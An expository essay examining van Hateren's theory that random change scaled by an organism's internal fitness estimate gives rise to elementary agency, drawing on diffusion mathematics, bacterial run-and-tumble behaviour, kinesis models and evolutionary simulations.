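# Does random variation steered by an internal estimate of fitness amount to agency?

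## The question and the ideas it rests on

Agency is the capacity to act rather than just undergo what happens. Philosophers and biologists disagree about how much a living thing needs for agency. According to one proposal, it needs only random change and something inside it that increases the randomness when things go badly and reduces it when they go well.

Suppose a bacterium is in a drop of water where the food has run out and a toxin is seeping in. It has inherited responses to some kinds of trouble, shaped by natural selection, such as swimming away or switching to a different sugar, but none of them helps here. Nothing in the cell indicates which change to its workings would help, so it changes at random, and the changes are large as long as its condition stays bad. Most do no good, and some make its condition worse, which makes the next changes larger still. Eventually one happens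 to help, the cell's condition improves, and the changes shrink, so the cell stays roughly as it is.

No single change was directed at a goal, yet an observer might well say that the bacterium looked for a way out and stopped when it found one. Does the bacterium act here, or do chance and chemistry merely move it about in a complicated way?

J. H. van Hateren, a researcher at the University of Groningen, argued in a series of papers between 2013 and 2021 that a loop of this kind gives an organism a goal of its own and an elementary form of agency. *The Natural Emergence of (Bio)Semiosic Phenomena* (van Hateren, 2015) describes the opposing view, that a detailed enough study of the organism's physiology would show its goals to be mere appearance. Saying that agency "emerges" from the physiology does not settle the question. Rolling could be called an emergent property of hard spheres, but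 anyone who knows a sphere's shape and material can predict that it will roll. Goals seem unlike anything in mechanics, so a theory in which they emerge has to explain how they do.

### The terms

*Fitness* (f) here means an organism's expected rate of reproduction at a given moment. A hare has lower fitness in a drought than in a wet spring, even if by luck it leaves more young in the drought. Biologists also use the word for the number of offspring an organism actually leaves, or for the average success of a trait. Van Hateren (2017), in *A Unifying Theory of Biological Function*, instead treats fitness as a tendency of the individual that changes with circumstances and drops to zero at death. The choice matters because a count of offspring would come too late to guide the organism that leaves them.

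*A theory of consciousness* (2018), another paper in the series, points out that no organism can observe its own fitness directly. A mechanism that responds to fitness therefore needs a stand-in. The *fitness estimate* (x) is the output of a process inside the organism that tracks its fitness, accurately or not. In a bacterium, the estimate might be lowered by a shortage of nutrients at the cell's sensors or by chemical signs that usually accompany an attack by amoebae. Van Hateren compares the estimate to a thermometer reading, and the process that produces it to a computer simulation of the weather, which is very different from the weather itself. Calling it an estimate does not imply that the organism is conscious or knows statistics. No single molecule has to carry the value, since the process may involve the organism's whole physiology. Van Hateren conjectures that organisms contain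 such a process.

The *accuracy of the estimate* (C) is how closely x matches f. A bacterium that senses sugar but not poison has a poor estimate in poisoned sugar water.

The *rate of random change* (R) is how much an organism's form or behaviour varies at random per unit of time. A cell that leaves errors in its copied DNA has a higher rate than one that corrects them. In these papers, "behaviour" includes physiological changes inside a single cell and the growth of a plant. The idea applies both to mutations, which change a line of descent over generations, and to changes in behaviour, which alter one organism during its life.

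The idea that most often causes trouble is the difference between the *mean* and the *variance* of a random change. Picture some trait as a position on a line, and each change as a step that a coin toss decides. If heads moves the organism one unit to the right and tails one unit to the left, the steps have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Make the steps ten units long and the mean is still 0, while the variance is 100. If instead heads gives three units to the right and tails gives one unit to the right, the variance is back at 1 but the mean is 2, and now the organism is heading somewhere. *Steered variability* is random change in which the estimate sets the variance and leaves the mean alone. In symbols, each step Δ comes from a bell curve centred on zero,

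$$\Delta \sim \mathcal{N}\left(0,\ \lambda(x)^2\right),$$

where λ, the typical size of a step, falls as the estimate x rises. Van Hateren (2013), in *Active causation and the origin of meaning*, gives the reason for leaving the mean alone: to shift it would be to favour a direction, and an organism that cannot foresee what a mutation will do to its fitness has no grounds for favouring one.

A *feedback loop* is a chain of causes that returns to its starting point. With a thermostat, for example, the room's temperature switches the heater on or off, and the heater changes the temperature. In the bacterium, the estimate sets the size of the next change, which alters the cell's fitness, and the estimate then shifts in response. A thermostat's correction has the right direction built in, since heating a cold room warms it, but the bacterium's estimate sets only the size of the change, not its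 direction.

*Foresight* is predicting the outcome of a particular option before taking it, and choosing on that basis, as a chess player does. *Active causation* attributes foresight to organisms with advanced nervous systems, which can simulate several alternatives and then pick one. Van Hateren calls what they do "purposeful rather than just goal-directed". *Goal-directed* means tending to reach or keep a certain state from many starting points and despite disturbances, though accounts differ on what else it requires.

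Fitness is an *expected* rate, so an estimate of it is in some sense about the future. But the estimate covers only how the organism is likely to fare as it now is, not what would follow from one change rather than another. Van Hateren grants it only "as if" foresight, because whatever it implies about the future rests on what worked for the organism's ancestors or on what the organism has learned.

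### Why selection alone gives only "as if" goals

The Darwinian explanation of a mountain hare's white winter coat doesn't require a purpose, even though the coat looks as though it exists to hide the hare. Some ancestral hares happened to have paler coats and left more young, and their descendants' white coats still hid them because the snow came back each winter. Had the snow stopped coming, the same history would have produced a conspicuous white animal on brown ground. Van Hateren writes that adaptations suit the present because they raised fitness in past environments and some features of the environment change slowly. The process keeps what happened to work, and nothing in it represents a future state. In the chapter *Universal Selection Theory* of *Without Miracles*, Gary Cziko puts the point in terms of hindsight: new variants arise blindly, and their usefulness shows only afterwards.

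Van Hateren argues that treating even survival as a real goal of every organism assumes that existing is better than not existing, a judgement that does not apply to ordinary physical systems. A salt crystal, for example, does not fail at anything when it dissolves. The organisms we find around us are the ones that persist and reproduce, but it takes a further argument to show that persisting matters to them.

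On this view, more elaborate mechanisms do not produce agency either. Biologists have extended the basic Darwinian account considerably, for example by including organisms that reshape their surroundings and so alter the selection that acts on their descendants. To van Hateren, these are still predictable causal loops with some added noise, and they no more produce agency than extra cogwheels make a clock an agent.

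Some organisms carry mutator genes, which raise the mutation rate. Selection can spread such a gene when the extra mutations happen to help, and the lineage then ends up with a mutation rate that suits its circumstances. This adjustment happens only after the fact, as some lineages survive and others die out. In van Hateren's extension of the Darwinian scheme, each organism's current estimate of its fitness sets the rate during its lifetime. *What does Maxwell's demon want from life?* (2014) makes the same distinction. It treats high fitness as an "as if" goal that an observer reads into the result, whereas the estimate is a variable that exists and has effects inside the organism.

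### Where the proposal comes from

The 2013 paper began with heredity. Cells under stress are known to mutate faster, and van Hateren built a toy population model around that fact before extending the idea to behaviour within a lifetime. Later papers applied the same loop to other old problems: how signs come to mean something to an organism, what it is for a heart to have a function, and, in van Hateren (2021), *A mechanism that realizes strong emergence*, whether a whole can have causal powers that are not determined by the powers and interactions of its parts. The symbol for the estimate changed from f with a hat to "f_est" and then to x, and the earlier papers call the arrangement "active causation".

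*Active causation* is explicitly inspired by the two-stage models of free will that go back to the psychologist William James. In those models, chance generates several options and a second, deterministic stage picks one. Van Hateren objects that the amount of chance in them does not depend on how well the organism is doing.

The broader idea behind this is *blind variation and selective retention*, which the American psychologist Donald Campbell set out in 1960 to explain how knowledge grows, from the first viruses to experimental physics. He restated his argument in a paper that the journal Evolution and Cognition printed in 1997, after his death. Roughly, he argued that wise anticipation only uses knowledge that somebody or something already had. A real gain in knowledge must go beyond what anyone could foresee, and in that sense the attempts that succeed start out as blind as the ones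 that fail. He thought such gains need a source of variation, a consistent way of selecting among the variants, and a means of preserving the ones selected. Campbell credited the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, among others, with seeing that trial-and-error learning and natural selection share this pattern.

"Blind" is a looser word than "random". Simonton (2022), the theory's most prolific later advocate, points out in his history *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity* that Campbell never required variations to be random and never precisely defined "blind". Campbell later tried "unjustified" as a replacement, but it did not catch on. Simonton himself equated "blind" with "random" for years, which he calls a mistake. In Cziko's example, a thief with a stolen bank card who tries every code from 0000 to 9999 in order is searching blindly but not randomly.

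Van Hateren's loop is narrower than Campbell's scheme because it requires random changes. It also differs in how it retains good states. In the bacterium, a good state lasts because the cell changes little while in it. Nothing compares the variants, discards the worse ones or keeps the better ones in a separate store.

### The argument for agency

Van Hateren does not lay the argument out as a numbered proof, but the papers support this reconstruction:

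1. *The loop favours states with a high estimate.* An organism moves quickly away from states where its estimate is low and slowly away from states where it is high, so it comes to spend more of its time in the latter. This is a statistical claim, and it holds whatever the estimate happens to track.

2. *A state that the loop favours in this way is a goal of the organism.* For van Hateren, a high estimate "must then be seen as a genuine goal". The thing that determines which states the loop favours is part of the organism and affects what it does next. An observer does not have to read the goal into the outcome afterwards.

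3. *The resulting behaviour is neither fixed in advance nor merely random, and the organism steers it.* Each change depends on an indeterminate factor, a chance event that no prior cause fixes. Its likely size depends on a determinate one, the estimate. Every trip round the loop mixes the two further, because today's estimate depends on yesterday's accidents. Nobody could predict the path in detail, yet its long-run course follows the estimate, and the estimate is the organism's own.

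4. *A system that steers its behaviour towards its own goal is an agent.* Van Hateren takes agency to be "the ability to initiate behavior that is significant to the agent itself", and treats the mixture of chance and determination as its signature. The wording has company elsewhere in biology: *The agency of organisms*, an overview of the idea that organisms help to direct their own evolution, also speaks of acting in ways "neither predetermined, nor random".

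The agency in question is modest. Van Hateren (2015), in *How the symbol grounding of living organisms can be realized*, calls it agency "in the narrow sense", and elsewhere prefers "some behavioural freedom" to "choice of action" because choosing seems to need sharply distinct options. This agency is also slow. A single random change looks the same whether or not an estimate set its likely size, and only a long run of changes reveals the steering, so the bacterium can't be said to have acted at any one moment.

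Van Hateren classes the cell's competent responses, such as swimming away from a toxin by a reliable inherited routine, as automatic. They involve agency at most indirectly, through whatever process first produced the routine. In his account, agency lies in the random variation that starts when no routine works.

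## How random change can favour a state without aiming at it

The argument for agency starts from the claim that an organism spends more of its time in the states where it changes little. This is true of some systems and false of others, and swimming bacteria provide examples of both.

### Ten states, one of them slow

A simple example is a system with ten possible states, one of which we call good. At each tick, the system either keeps its current state or redraws it at random from all ten, so a redraw sometimes returns the same state. The probability of a redraw is 0.05 per tick in the good state and 0.5 in each of the other nine.

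Because the draw is uniform, one redraw in ten lands on the good state. The system then waits 1/0.05 = 20 ticks, on average, for its next redraw. The other nine redraws land on ordinary states, where the wait is only 1/0.5 = 2 ticks. Ten redraws therefore take about 20 + 9 × 2 = 38 ticks, and the system spends 20 of them in the good state:

$$\frac{20}{38} \approx 53\%.$$

With the same redraw probability everywhere, the good state would get 10%, whether that probability was high or low.

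Slowing down in the good state makes the system stay there longer but doesn't help it find that state. From an ordinary state, the chance of reaching the good one is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 per tick, so the search takes 20 ticks on average. The system then keeps the good state for about 22 ticks. A system that redraws with probability 0.5 everywhere searches just as quickly but keeps the good state for only about two ticks. A system that redraws with probability 0.05 everywhere also keeps it for about 22 ticks but takes 200 to find it.

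"Good" is only a label here. If the slow state were the worst of the ten, the system would still spend 53% of its time in it.

The size of the effect depends on the number of states. If there are N states and the system redraws k times less often in the good state than in each of the others, it spends a share k/(k + N − 1) of its time in the good state. With a tenfold difference and a thousand states, that share is about 1%, which is about ten times what chance would give but still leaves the system in other states 99% of the time. A living thing has far more than a thousand possible forms, so this mechanism can keep it in good forms most of the time only if many forms are good or if redrawing slows very sharply in the good ones.

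### When slow states get no extra time

The calculation relied on redraws landing on every state equally often. In general,

$$\text{share of time} \;\propto\; \text{share of visits} \times \text{average length of a visit}.$$

Calvert (2026), in *Boltzmann-like occupation of nonequilibrium steady states on dense disordered networks*, describes the two factors as a state's accessibility and its stability. Slowing down in a state raises its stability, but the gain can vanish if the state is also hard to reach. Suppose redraws in the ten-state system hit the good state only once in a hundred times, with everything else as before. A hundred redraws then take 20 + 99 × 2 = 218 ticks, and the system spends 20 of them, or 9%, in the good state, which is less than the 10% it would spend there with equal rates and a fair draw.

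Systems do not always spend more time in the states they leave more slowly, as Calvert and Randall (2023) point out in *A local-global principle for nonequilibrium steady states*. How fast a system leaves a state depends on that state alone, but how much time it spends there also depends on the rates of change everywhere else. They prove that the time spent in a state is exactly proportional to 1/(rate of leaving) if the jumps between states, ignoring the waiting times between them, visit every state equally often. The rule can also hold approximately when visits are uneven, for instance if the slow states get the most visits.

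Calvert's 2026 paper proves that the rule becomes exact for very large networks in which each state connects directly to many others and the connection strengths are random. But *Correlation thresholds in the steady states of particle systems and spin glasses* (2025) points out that many systems cannot obey it even roughly, and that whether a system does can depend sensitively on its parameters. A mutation or a small change of behaviour usually leads to a form close to the present one, so an organism's possible forms probably do not make up a densely connected network, and a walker taking short steps is a better model.

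### A walker that moves faster in some places

Put the walker on a line, and let y be its position (x already stands for the fitness estimate). The diffusion coefficient D(y) measures how quickly random steps spread walkers out around y. Divide the line into closely spaced sites, and let a walker at site i hop left or right with equal probability, at a rate proportional to the value of D at that site. If the line has closed ends, then in the long run as many walkers must hop from site i to site i + 1 as hop back. With p for the density of walkers,

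$$p_i D_i = p_{i+1} D_{i+1}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p(y) \propto \frac{1}{D(y)}.$$

Walkers are four times as rare where D is four times as large. D grows with the square of the step size, so an organism that halves its typical step in some region becomes four times as likely to be at any given point there, provided the steps are short compared with the region.

The result changes if the rate of a hop depends on conditions halfway between the two sites rather than at the site the walker is leaving. A hop from i to i + 1 then has the same rate as the hop back, so hops in the two directions balance only when the two sites have equal densities, and walkers spread evenly along the line. They still move more slowly in some places than in others, but they no longer gather in the slow ones.

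Physicists know this as the problem of interpreting the noise. The usual equation for such a walker is

$$dY = \sqrt{2D(Y)}\; dB,$$

where dB is a tiny random kick. The equation leaves open which value of D applies while the kick is moving the walker, and the difference does not go away as the kicks get smaller. There are three common readings, named after Itô, Stratonovich, and Hänggi and Klimontovich. In a closed box, as Pacheco-Pozo, Balcerek and colleagues (2024), in *Langevin equation in heterogeneous landscapes*, report, they lead to densities proportional to 1/D, to 1/√D, and to no dependence on D at all.

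In *On the modelling of spatially heterogeneous nonlocal diffusion*, Alfaro, Giletti and colleagues (2021) frame the choice as one of where, between a jump's departure and arrival points, local conditions determine how often or how far the walker jumps. The table follows from their equations for short jumps. Its last column is for a box with two halves of equal size, where D is four times as large in one half as in the other.

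| Reading | Point of the jump where conditions count | Long-run density | Time in the slow half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Itô | departure | ∝ 1/D | 80% |
| Stratonovich | a quarter of the way along | ∝ 1/√D | 67% |
| Hänggi-Klimontovich | halfway | uniform | 50% |
| (no common name) | arrival | ∝ D | 20% |

(Textbooks usually distinguish the three named readings by the moment at which they evaluate D, at the start, middle or end of a short time interval. That is a different scale from the distance along a jump, so "middle" means Stratonovich there.)

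In the last row the effect is reversed. When conditions at the destination govern the jump, walkers gather where movement is fastest. Whether random change favours the slow states therefore depends on what physically controls the change as well as on the mathematics.

Mutation fairly clearly belongs in the departure class, because the parent's state affects the number of copying errors before the offspring exists. Alfaro and colleagues put models in which mutation depends on the parent's fitness in this class, and van Hateren's simulations belong there too, since the parent's type fixes the size of the mutation. The definition of steered variability also supports this classification, because it requires steps with a mean of zero, and Pacheco-Pozo and colleagues show that only the Itô reading leaves the walker's average position unchanged. Under the other two readings, a walker that starts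 on the boundary between a slow and a fast region drifts, on average, towards the fast one, which weakens or cancels the effect of longer stays in the slow one.

Some random change favours no state. Cates (2012) points out in *Diffusive transport without detailed balance in motile bacteria* that small particles suspended in a liquid at a single temperature spread evenly, even if the liquid is thicker in some places than in others. A particle in the thick part takes longer to get out, but particles outside also take longer to get in. *Multiplicative Lévy processes* (2009) gives a rule of thumb for choosing between the Itô and Stratonovich readings. Itô suits noise made of clearly separated pulses, while Stratonovich suits noise that comes from outside the system and in which each kick resembles the one before it. Mutations look like separated pulses. A plant whose growth wanders under slowly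 varying weather may be closer to the Stratonovich case, where the favouring still occurs but is weaker.

Physicists have not settled which reading applies in every case. *Itô versus Hänggi-Klimontovich* (2023) argues that the Hänggi-Klimontovich reading fits its own classical examples worse than the other two do. To help settle such cases by measurement, Pacheco-Pozo and colleagues propose releasing particles at the boundary between two liquids, tracking them, and inferring the reading from the fraction found on each side. In 100 simulated repeats with a realistic amount of data, their method recovered the reading they had built in, with a modest error.

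### Bacteria that run and tumble

The bacterium *E. coli* swims in a fairly straight line for about a second, at roughly 20 micrometres per second, then tumbles on the spot for about a tenth of a second and sets off in a new random direction. The more often it tumbles, the more slowly it spreads. In one dimension, if tumbles take no time, the diffusion coefficient is D = v²/γ, where v is the swimming speed and γ the rate of tumbling. By the 1/D rule, a bacterium that tumbled more often in good places ought to gather in them.

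Cates reviews an exact result for bacteria moving along a line, whose speed and tumbling rate depend only on their position. In the long run, their density is inversely proportional to their speed and does not depend on their tumbling rate.

If the ends are closed, then in the long run as many bacteria must pass any given point moving right as moving left. Tumbling turns some right-movers into left-movers and some left-movers into right-movers, and because the two groups are equally large, the exchanges cancel, however frequent they are. The flow of right-movers, which is their density times their speed, therefore has to be the same everywhere, so bacteria are dense where they are slow. Cates compares them to pedestrians on a shopping street, who accumulate in front of an interesting window because they slow down there. Frequent turning has no such effect, because it keeps bacteria deep inside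 a zone from getting out but also turns back many of those that were on their way in.

D alone does not determine the density. Halving the speed in a region divides D by four there and doubles the density. Quadrupling the tumbling rate there instead also divides D by four but leaves the density unchanged.

Real tumbles take time, and a cell makes no headway while tumbling. More frequent tumbling therefore lowers its average speed, so bacteria gather somewhat where they tumble most. This is a problem for a simple version of van Hateren's loop, in which random change increases when the estimate of fitness is low. If a cell responds only to its current surroundings and tumbles more often when they are bad, it follows this rule but spends slightly more time in the bad places.

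*E. coli* avoids the problem by comparing. Its internal chemistry registers whether the concentration of, say, a nutrient has been rising or falling over roughly the duration of a run. If the concentration has risen, the next tumble comes later. The tumbling rate then depends on the direction of travel as well as on position. For a bacterium that moves along a line at constant speed, *Large deviations at various levels for run-and-tumble processes with space-dependent velocities* (2021) gives the long-run density as

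$$p(y) \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{1}{v}\int_0^y \left[\gamma_-(s)-\gamma_+(s)\right]ds\right),$$

where γ₊ is the rate at which right-movers turn round and γ₋ the rate at which left-movers do. If both rates depend on position in the same way, the bracket is zero and the density is flat. If right-movers turn less often than left-movers in some stretch, because the food lies to the right, the density climbs towards the food. In the simple model of *Trapping of a run-and-tumble particle in an inhomogeneous domain* (2021), where the turning rates respond to the change in concentration along the path, the density peaks exactly where the attractant does.

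Each new heading is still random, and the cell does not predict how good it will be. But comparing estimates over time shows whether the current heading is a good one, which the present level of an estimate does not. A cell that lengthens good runs and shortens bad ones does more than vary the amount of randomness.

### What "purely for statistical reasons" leaves out

Van Hateren writes that forms with high estimated fitness appear sticky, and forms with low estimated fitness repellent, "purely for statistical reasons". He compares this to a drop of ink in water with zones of different temperatures. The ink gathers in the cold zones because it leaves the warm ones faster.

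Leaving a state faster is not enough for the claim to hold, as the particles in the unevenly thick liquid show. Temperature differences may be a special case, since Alfaro and colleagues mention that Chapman first derived the 1/D law to explain how heat affects diffusion. The state the organism is leaving must also determine the size or rate of the change, and slow states must not be correspondingly harder to enter. A cell gathers in good places if its position changes by random steps that are smaller there, but not if its heading changes at random and does so less often there.

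These conditions are not very demanding, and van Hateren's models of mutation meet them. None of them requires foresight or a preferred direction, so random change can still favour a state without aiming at it. But whether they hold depends on how a particular organism works, so anyone applying the mechanism to a real cell, plant or animal has to check them. Knowing only that the organism varies more when it is doing badly is not enough to tell where it will end up.

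### The comb simulation

Van Hateren demonstrates the effect in isolation from fitness, using a simulated population of organisms whose hereditary type is a whole number. An offspring's type differs from its parent's by a random step drawn from a bell curve. The typical step is 0.5 for one type in four and 3.5 for the others, so a plot of typical step against type looks like the teeth of a comb.

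Fitness in the model depends on how far a type is from a slowly drifting value that represents the environment. The low-mutation types get no fitness bonus. In van Hateren's illustration, they might be organisms with slightly larger bodies, where body size does not affect reproduction. Yet after ten lifetimes the population has a comb shape too, with a peak at each low-mutation type. Van Hateren reports that it looks much the same at any time after the first few lifetimes.

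A rough calculation that ignores selection gives a sense of how strong the effect is. About three in four offspring of a low-mutation parent are also low-mutation. Offspring of the other types scatter so widely that about one in four lands on a low-mutation type, the proportion expected by chance. Gains and losses balance when the low-mutation types hold about half the population, although they make up only a quarter of the types. Each then holds about three times as many individuals as each of the other types. The 1/D rule predicts a factor of 49, the square of 3.5/0.5, but it assumes steps much shorter than the distance over which conditions change, and here a typical step of 3.5 is nearly as long as the gap between two teeth.

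So the population gathers wherever the mutation size is small, only because it is small. Van Hateren concludes that whatever controls the mutation size acts as an implicit goal of the lineage, but this needs a separate argument. He also concedes that a comb like this would be unlikely to evolve. A lineage that used resources to gather at useless types would lose out to one that did not, so the mechanism can last only if the slow states have high fitness.

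### Staying where reproduction is good

Gorban and Çabukoğlu (2018), in *Basic Model of Purposeful Kinesis*, study a case in which they are. Biologists call movement guided towards better conditions *taxis*. *Kinesis* is a change in how much an animal moves, with no change in direction, in response to the conditions where it is. The model turns a rule of thumb into an equation: let well enough alone. For a population with density u,

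$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} = D_0\,\nabla\!\cdot\!\left(e^{-\alpha r}\,\nabla u\right) + r\,u.$$

Here r is the local reproduction coefficient, the rate at which the population grows or shrinks at a given place and time. The first term on the right describes spreading and the second births and deaths. Animals diffuse at the ordinary rate D₀ when r is zero. Their diffusion falls exponentially as r rises, with a steepness set by the constant α. With α = 5, a value from the simulations, diffusion drops to 37% of the ordinary rate at r = 0.2 and rises to 272% at r = −0.2. The animals in effect have a perfect estimate of local reproduction, and they use it only to adjust how much they move. Gorban and Çabukoğlu use "purposeful" to mean that such behaviour can be optimal for reproduction, not that the animals intend anything.

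The spreading term follows the Hänggi-Klimontovich reading, so without births and deaths the animals would end up evenly spread, however much their mobility varied. Any benefit in this model must therefore come from reproduction, not from the stickiness in the comb simulation. Animals born in a good place tend to stay and breed there instead of diffusing away to places where they would do worse.

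The simulations include two situations in which kinesis helps a population. In the first, food is concentrated in a single patch, and a population with kinesis grows to a higher peak there and uses up the food faster than one with constant diffusion. In the second, two populations that differ only in whether they have kinesis share a food supply that fluctuates in space and time, and the population without kinesis dies out.

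A rule that serves each animal's present reproduction can hold back the population over the longer run. This can happen in species with an *Allee effect*, where individuals do worse when there are too few of them around, for example because they cannot find mates, and below a certain density the population shrinks. Gorban and Çabukoğlu model such a species starting as a small, dense cluster in an otherwise empty landscape. Kinesis slows its expansion because animals in the cluster are doing well and seldom leave. Animals with constant diffusion wander out into thinly populated areas. They do worse there at first, but they eventually fill those areas.

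The same species can also benefit from kinesis. If diffusion is fast enough, a population without kinesis thins out until its density is below the threshold everywhere, and it goes extinct. With kinesis, the animals in the dense centre stay there and the population can survive. *Impact of the purposeful kinesis on running waves* (Çabukoğlu, 2018) reports further simulations in which a population with an Allee effect and a weak kinesis response (α = 1) still died out, while one with a stronger response and slower diffusion survived.

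Kinesis can slow expansion even without an Allee effect. Çabukoğlu simulated a species that reproduces best where it has least competition, and found that the stronger its kinesis, the more slowly it advanced into empty territory. This happens because the empty land at the front offers the best conditions for reproduction, so the animals there move least.

Movement also costs energy, which the first model ignores. In *Mobility cost and degenerated diffusion in kinesis models* (2018), Gorban and Çabukoğlu subtract from r a cost proportional to mobility. This creates a vicious circle in bad conditions: animals move more because they are doing badly, and moving makes them do worse. If μ₀ is the mobility that the conditions would call for without a cost, and C is the cost per unit of mobility, the actual mobility μ has to satisfy

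$$\mu = \mu_0\, e^{\alpha C \mu}.$$

This equation has a solution only when αCμ₀ is at most 1/e, about 0.37. As conditions worsen, mobility rises until αCμ₀ reaches this limit, beyond which no level of movement satisfies the rule. Gorban and Çabukoğlu suggest that the animals then stop moving altogether, though they describe this as the simplest assumption, not a consequence of the equation. If they are right, an organism would vary most when its situation is bad but not desperate, whereas in van Hateren's simulations variation keeps increasing as fitness falls towards zero.

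Finally, moving away from a bad place makes sense only if the place is likely to stay bad. Gorban and Çabukoğlu illustrate this with an animal that can breed in one of two locations. Suppose that a location yields two surviving young in a good season and none in a bad one, and that the animal knows only how the last season went where it is. After a bad season, it can expect 1 surviving young if it moves. If conditions switch with a probability of 10% from one season to the next, it can expect only 0.2 if it stays, so moving is better. If they switch with a probability of 90%, it can expect 1.8 if it stays, because a bad season is usually followed by a good one. The rule "stay when it is good, move when it is bad" is then the opposite of the best one.

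## What makes the internal signal an estimate of fitness

In the comb simulation, the population gathered at types that gave it no benefit, because those types mutated least. The same mechanism helps an organism only if whatever controls its random change responds to its fitness. But many things in a cell respond to fitness without representing it in any interesting sense.

A starving bacterium slows down. If it also copies its DNA less accurately because it lacks the energy for proofreading, its random change increases as its fitness falls, as steered variability requires. But the extra errors look like plain damage, and it seems odd to say that the cell has estimated anything.

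Three things in this example are easy to confuse: the cell's fitness, the physical effects of whatever lowered it, and an estimate of it. The sluggishness and the copying errors are physical effects of the shortage that also lowered the cell's fitness. Van Hateren treats fitness as a summary of the many factors behind it, with no causal power of its own, so these are effects of low fitness only in a loose sense. An estimate, if the cell has one, is an internal signal that stands for fitness and can be inaccurate.

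A mismatch between a signal and fitness is a mistake only if the signal fails to meet some standard. A well-fed cell with a defective proofreading enzyme also makes extra copying errors, but those errors are not a false signal of famine. Theories of meaning differ on where such a standard could come from, and van Hateren looks for it in evolution.

### A contest between populations

Van Hateren's evolutionary model has the same hereditary types and drifting environment as the comb simulation. With h for an organism's type and E for the environment, fitness in expected offspring per lifetime is

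$$f = 3\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{(h-E)^2}{50}\right)\exp\!\left(-\frac{N}{10{,}000}\right),$$

where N is the total number of organisms. The first exponential lowers fitness when type and environment differ, and the second lowers it for everyone when the population is large. A type grows in number while f is above 1 and declines while it is below. The environment changes on many timescales at once, from a small fraction of a lifetime to about forty lifetimes, so a lineage can keep up with some of the changes but not with others.

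The typical size of a mutational step serves as the rate of random change. Van Hateren sets it with the rule

$$R = 2.0 \times \frac{1.8}{x + 0.1}.$$

An estimate of 0.2 gives a typical step of 12, an estimate of 1 gives about 3.3, and an estimate of 3 gives about 1.2. The 2.0 is close to the best fixed step size for this environment, and the fraction scales it up or down. The 0.1 keeps the step from growing without limit as the estimate approaches zero.

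The table shows what the two equations imply when there are 5,000 organisms and the estimate equals fitness. The last two columns give the share of offspring that land within five units of E, where fitness is above 1.

| Parent's distance from E | Fitness | Typical step under the rule | Well-matched offspring, under the rule | Well-matched offspring, step fixed at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 99% | 99% |
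| 5 | 1.1 | 3.0 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.25 | 10.4 | 24% | 0.6% |
| 15 | 0.02 | 30 | 12% | almost none |

Steering makes little difference to a well-matched organism, but it matters a great deal after the environment has jumped. A hundred organisms at a distance of 10 leave only about 25 offspring in total. Under the rule, about six of those are well matched, and their descendants can multiply. With the step fixed at 2, the expected number of well-matched offspring is 0.15. A step fixed at 10 would produce about as many as the rule does, but it would also scatter the offspring of perfectly matched parents, leaving only 38% of them within five units of E.

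Van Hateren ran 100 contests, each between a population that followed the rule and one with a fixed step size, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.5 across the contests. The two populations started out equal and shared the same limited resources, so growth in either one lowered the fitness of both. Van Hateren compared their numbers after 300 lifetimes and again after 600. Their relative numbers fluctuated, but the population that followed the rule came out ahead in all 100 contests and was gradually driving the other to extinction.

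A second version adds behaviour that changes within a lifetime. Fitness now depends on the distance between E and h + b, where b is the organism's current behaviour. Van Hateren (2015), in *Extensive fitness and human cooperation*, suggests thinking of h as inherited body weight, b as an adjustment made by eating more or less, and E as the weight that suits the surroundings. A behaviour lasts about a twenty-fifth of a lifetime, and the rule for behavioural steps has 0.5 in place of 2.0. In another 100 contests, both populations steered their mutations but only one steered its behaviour. The other changed its behaviour in steps of a fixed typical size, between 0.01 and 0.6. The population that steered its behaviour did better every time, after both 30 and 60 lifetimes.

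### What the contests leave open

In this toy model, van Hateren chose the rule and its parameters by hand because they worked well, and did not look for better ones. No mutation in the model is lethal in itself, whereas some mutations in real organisms are lethal in any environment. The model also treats numbers of organisms as continuous, which in effect makes the population infinite. Ten badly matched organisms at a distance of 10 would have 0.6 well-matched offspring on average. In the model, that fraction of an organism survives and multiplies, but in a real pond there would often be no well-matched offspring at all.

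A more serious limit is that the estimate in the main runs equals true fitness. The simulated organisms are given it and don't have to evolve it or spend resources on it. So the contests show that a population would benefit from a good estimate, not that evolution would produce one. They also can't distinguish an estimate of fitness from an effect of fitness, because the starving cell would win the same contests if its copying errors followed its fitness according to the same rule.

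Van Hateren did try some deliberate errors in the estimate, including changing the maximum fitness or the width of the fitness curve by 10%, and misreading the distance between type and environment by one unit. The results were similar. But these errors are mild. At a distance of five units, a misreading of one unit changes the estimate by about a fifth, and the estimate still ranks good states above bad ones almost everywhere. The error is much worse when a bacterium cannot detect the poison in its water.

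Van Hateren also tested whether the steering leaves a trace in a line of descent. The test compares the probability of the line's sequence of mutations under the rule with its probability under the fixed step size least favorable to the rule. The evidence for the rule typically became very strong over time, and it built up faster when fitness was low. But this shows only that something varied the step size in a particular pattern. A signal unrelated to fitness, such as one that followed the phases of the moon, could leave an equally clear trace.

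### Why selection should improve the estimate

The case for an evolved estimate therefore rests on an argument outside the simulations. Organisms stay longer in forms where the signal is high. If the signal matches fitness, these are the forms that reproduce best, so average fitness rises, whereas a signal unrelated to fitness brings no such benefit. Van Hateren adds that even a weak match helps a little and a better match helps more, so selection can improve the signal in small steps.

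Selection will not make the internal estimate of fitness perfect. Sensors and the processing behind them require energy and materials, and learning takes time. Some errors also reduce fitness too little for selection to remove them, because the disadvantage may not last long enough in a changing environment, and chance can outweigh it in a small population.

Selection can favour signals that carry information about fitness, but it does not push a signal's value towards the actual number of expected offspring. Suppose that a cell's signal is always exactly half its fitness, and that the cell's rule for random change doubles the signal before using it. Its random changes then have the same typical size as those of a cell with a perfect estimate. Selection acts on how random change depends on circumstances, so it favours neither cell over the other. Van Hateren's argument can survive this if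 an "accurate" signal is one that corresponds reliably to fitness, not one that equals it.

### When the estimate is wrong

Van Hateren describes several ways an estimate of fitness can go wrong. It can omit a factor that matters, as when a bacterium has no sensor for a new toxin. It can include the right factor but rely on a poor measurement or give it the wrong weight. It can also respond to something irrelevant, such as a harmless chemical that resembles a dangerous one. An organism may be unable to exclude an irrelevant input if it can't easily separate that input from a useful one.

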